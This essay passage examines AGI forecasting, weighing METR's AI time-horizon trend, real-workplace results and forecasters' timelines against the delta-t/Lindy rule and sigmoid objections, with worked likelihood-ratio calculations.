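The growth rate is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, an error of that size changes the forecast date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

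The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. Developers have improved their models at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where success is easy to check. The models may therefore have improved most at tasks that are easiest to turn into benchmarks. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

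For the November update, METR added some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at judgment too, although there are too few such tasks to estimate how fast. Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar".

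Results from real workplaces are less impressive than benchmark results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap could arise because employees give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, or leave out information that a colleague would already have.

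This gap matters less than it seems to if the horizon on real work is growing as fast as METR's. Suppose AGI requires an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person a full work year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from nine minutes, the horizon has to double almost fourteen times. That takes about four years if it doubles every 3.6 months, eight if every seven months, and fourteen if every year. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's chart suggests. Four months is a short time, but if the difference in growth persists, it matters much more than the present gap.

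The work year in this example is also an arbitrary target. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used METR's chart to predict when there will be an *automated coder*, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know what horizon this requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered his own requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With a 3.6-month doubling time, this moves the date forward by only about six months. But if AGI needs an ability that the tasks don't test, reaching the required horizon would not be enough.

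### Combining progress with elapsed time

Forecasters who extrapolate recent progress expect AGI much sooner than the delta-t rule implies. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will probably have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, which is more than most definitions of AGI require. If the search for AGI began in 1956, the delta-t rule gives it about a 1.5% chance of arriving before 2028.

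*METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to AGI, close to Demis Hassabis's forecast, even though it predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027.

Such forecasts can change quickly. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. In August, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%, and by November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The November change was mainly due to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI assistance alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

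Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had reached only about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. Cotra was too cautious in January 2026, expecting METR's longest time horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By November it was about a work week.

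A forecaster who starts from the delta-t rule's 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years has odds of 1 to 7. If the progress we have observed is seven times as likely when AGI is less than ten years away as when it is further off, the odds become 7 to 7, or a 50% chance.

People disagree about that ratio. Two forecasters might both think there would be a 70% chance of seeing progress like this if AGI were less than ten years away. One thinks the chance would be only 5% if AGI were further away than that. The ratio is then 14, and the chance of AGI within ten years rises to 67%. The other thinks AI companies would do well on easily checked tasks even if AGI were decades away, and puts that chance at 35%. The ratio is then 2, and the chance of AGI within ten years rises only to 22%.

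The second forecaster can point out that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and AGI did not arrive in the next ten years. The first can reply that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas today's models write software, prove theorems and hold conversations.

Either forecaster could also overestimate the ratio by counting related evidence several times. Suppose the results from METR's horizons, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath would each justify a ratio of 3. If they were independent, the combined ratio would be 27, and the chance of AGI within ten years would be 79%. But the same companies improved the same models with similar methods, so success on one test makes success on the others less surprising. If the three results amount to one piece of evidence, the ratio stays at 3 and the chance is 30%.

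We can also work backward from a forecast to see how strong the evidence would have to be for someone who started with the delta-t rule's prediction to reach it.

| Forecast | Chance under the delta-t rule | Forecast chance | Ratio required |
|---|---|---|---|
| All white-collar work automated before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) | 1.5% | 35% to 65% | about 35 to 120 |
| AGI within three years (*METR Time Horizons*) | 4% | 50% | 23 |
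| AGI within ten years, at even odds | 12.5% | 50% | 7 |

Ratios this large are possible. The raffle ticket gave a ratio of 100, but in that example we knew exactly how many tickets each tub held. Nobody knows how often AI progress this fast would lead to AGI within a year or two.

### Applying the rule to the trend

People often object to forecasts based on recent progress by saying that exponential growth always levels off eventually, forming an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander agrees, but argues that people often expect this to happen too soon. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power, but both trends continued.

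Alexander's main example is METR's chart. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted various curves to the data and predicted that growth would slow. Alexander reports that the next model released did not fit that prediction. METR explains that such curves are unreliable because the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where growth will stop.

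When a logistic curve, the usual kind of sigmoid, reaches 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential curve it started out following. Errors in measuring time horizons are much larger than that. If the horizon initially doubles every 3.6 months, it takes slightly less than a year to go from 10% of the ceiling to 50%. The failed forecast is therefore evidence against one predicted ceiling, but today's data cannot rule out a slowdown that becomes obvious next year.

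Alexander thinks that people who predict a slowdown should either explain what will cause it or treat AI as a mystery and use the Lindy effect. Many people date the current era of AI from 2019, which makes seven years of rapid improvement so far. The Lindy effect then gives a median of seven more years, with a 12.5% chance that the trend ends within one year and a 22% chance (2/9) that it ends within two. On these figures, the trend will probably last long enough to test the forecasts for 2027.

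The rule therefore favors the continuation of whatever we choose to time. Seventy years of searching without AGI suggest many more years without it, but seven years of rapid progress suggest several more years of rapid progress, which could be enough to reach AGI.

Alexander introduces the Lindy effect with a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago and is therefore very unlikely to erupt in the next hour. The search for AGI is more like that geyser than like his trend, because people are waiting for something that has not happened. But people can also observe progress toward AGI, as if visitors to the geyser could see the water getting hotter.

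The two forecasts can both be right only if AGI is far beyond what the trend will soon reach. The delta-t rule gives the trend a 7/12, or 58%, chance of lasting another five years. With a 1956 start, it gives AGI a 5/75, or 6.7%, chance of arriving in that time. If five more years of progress would certainly be enough for AGI, the chance of AGI would have to be at least 58%. To keep that chance at 6.7%, a forecaster would have to believe that five more years of progress have at most about an 11% chance of being enough, assuming the chance of being enough does not depend on whether the trend lasts.

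As with Weatherson's two plays, we can't decide from ignorance alone which fact's age to use. The choice here depends on how much more progress AGI requires, so the forecaster needs an opinion about AI as well as the two ages.

### Do trends last the way the rule requires?

Alexander's calculation is right only if the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. He admits that he does not know what this assumption means for AI, and he offers no data on how long trends usually last.

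His examples are not a fair test of the rule, because he chose birth rates and solar power for having continued and the airspeed record for having stopped rising. A fair test would take trends that were ten years old at some date, chosen without regard to what happened next, and check whether half of them lasted another ten years, as the rule predicts.

Without such data, we can still see how much the results depend on the assumption. The table compares that assumption with a constant hazard rate of 1/7 per year, the rate the delta-t rule gives today for a seven-year-old trend.

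| The trend lasts at least another | Delta-t rule | Constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 78% | 75% |
| 5 years | 58% | 49% |
| 10 years | 41% | 24% |
| 20 years | 26% | 6% |

The assumption hardly affects Alexander's forecast for the next two years, but it greatly affects the forecast of anyone who thinks AGI needs another ten or twenty years of progress.

Either pattern is plausible. If some trends are much more durable than others, old trends will tend to continue for longer than new ones. But exponential growth uses up resources. If annual spending on AI infrastructure, now close to $1 trillion, doubled every year, it would exceed the output of the world economy in about seven years. A trend that depends on growing spending would have a rising hazard rate, and its chance of lasting another twenty years would be even lower than 6%.

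A new technology can keep a trend going after the old technology reaches its limit. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each of which improved for a time and then leveled off. It stopped at about 3,500 kilometers per hour, when nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation. Anyone forecasting the record would have had to decide whether to measure the trend's age from the first airplanes or from the latest type of engine, and AI forecasters face a similar choice.

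Alexander describes the rule as predicting when a trend will next change shape, based on the time since its last change. METR's time horizons began growing faster around 2024, so by that definition the present trend is about three years old. The rule then gives it a 2/5, or 40%, chance of changing within two years, instead of 22%. That change could be another acceleration. Cotra notes that Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI.
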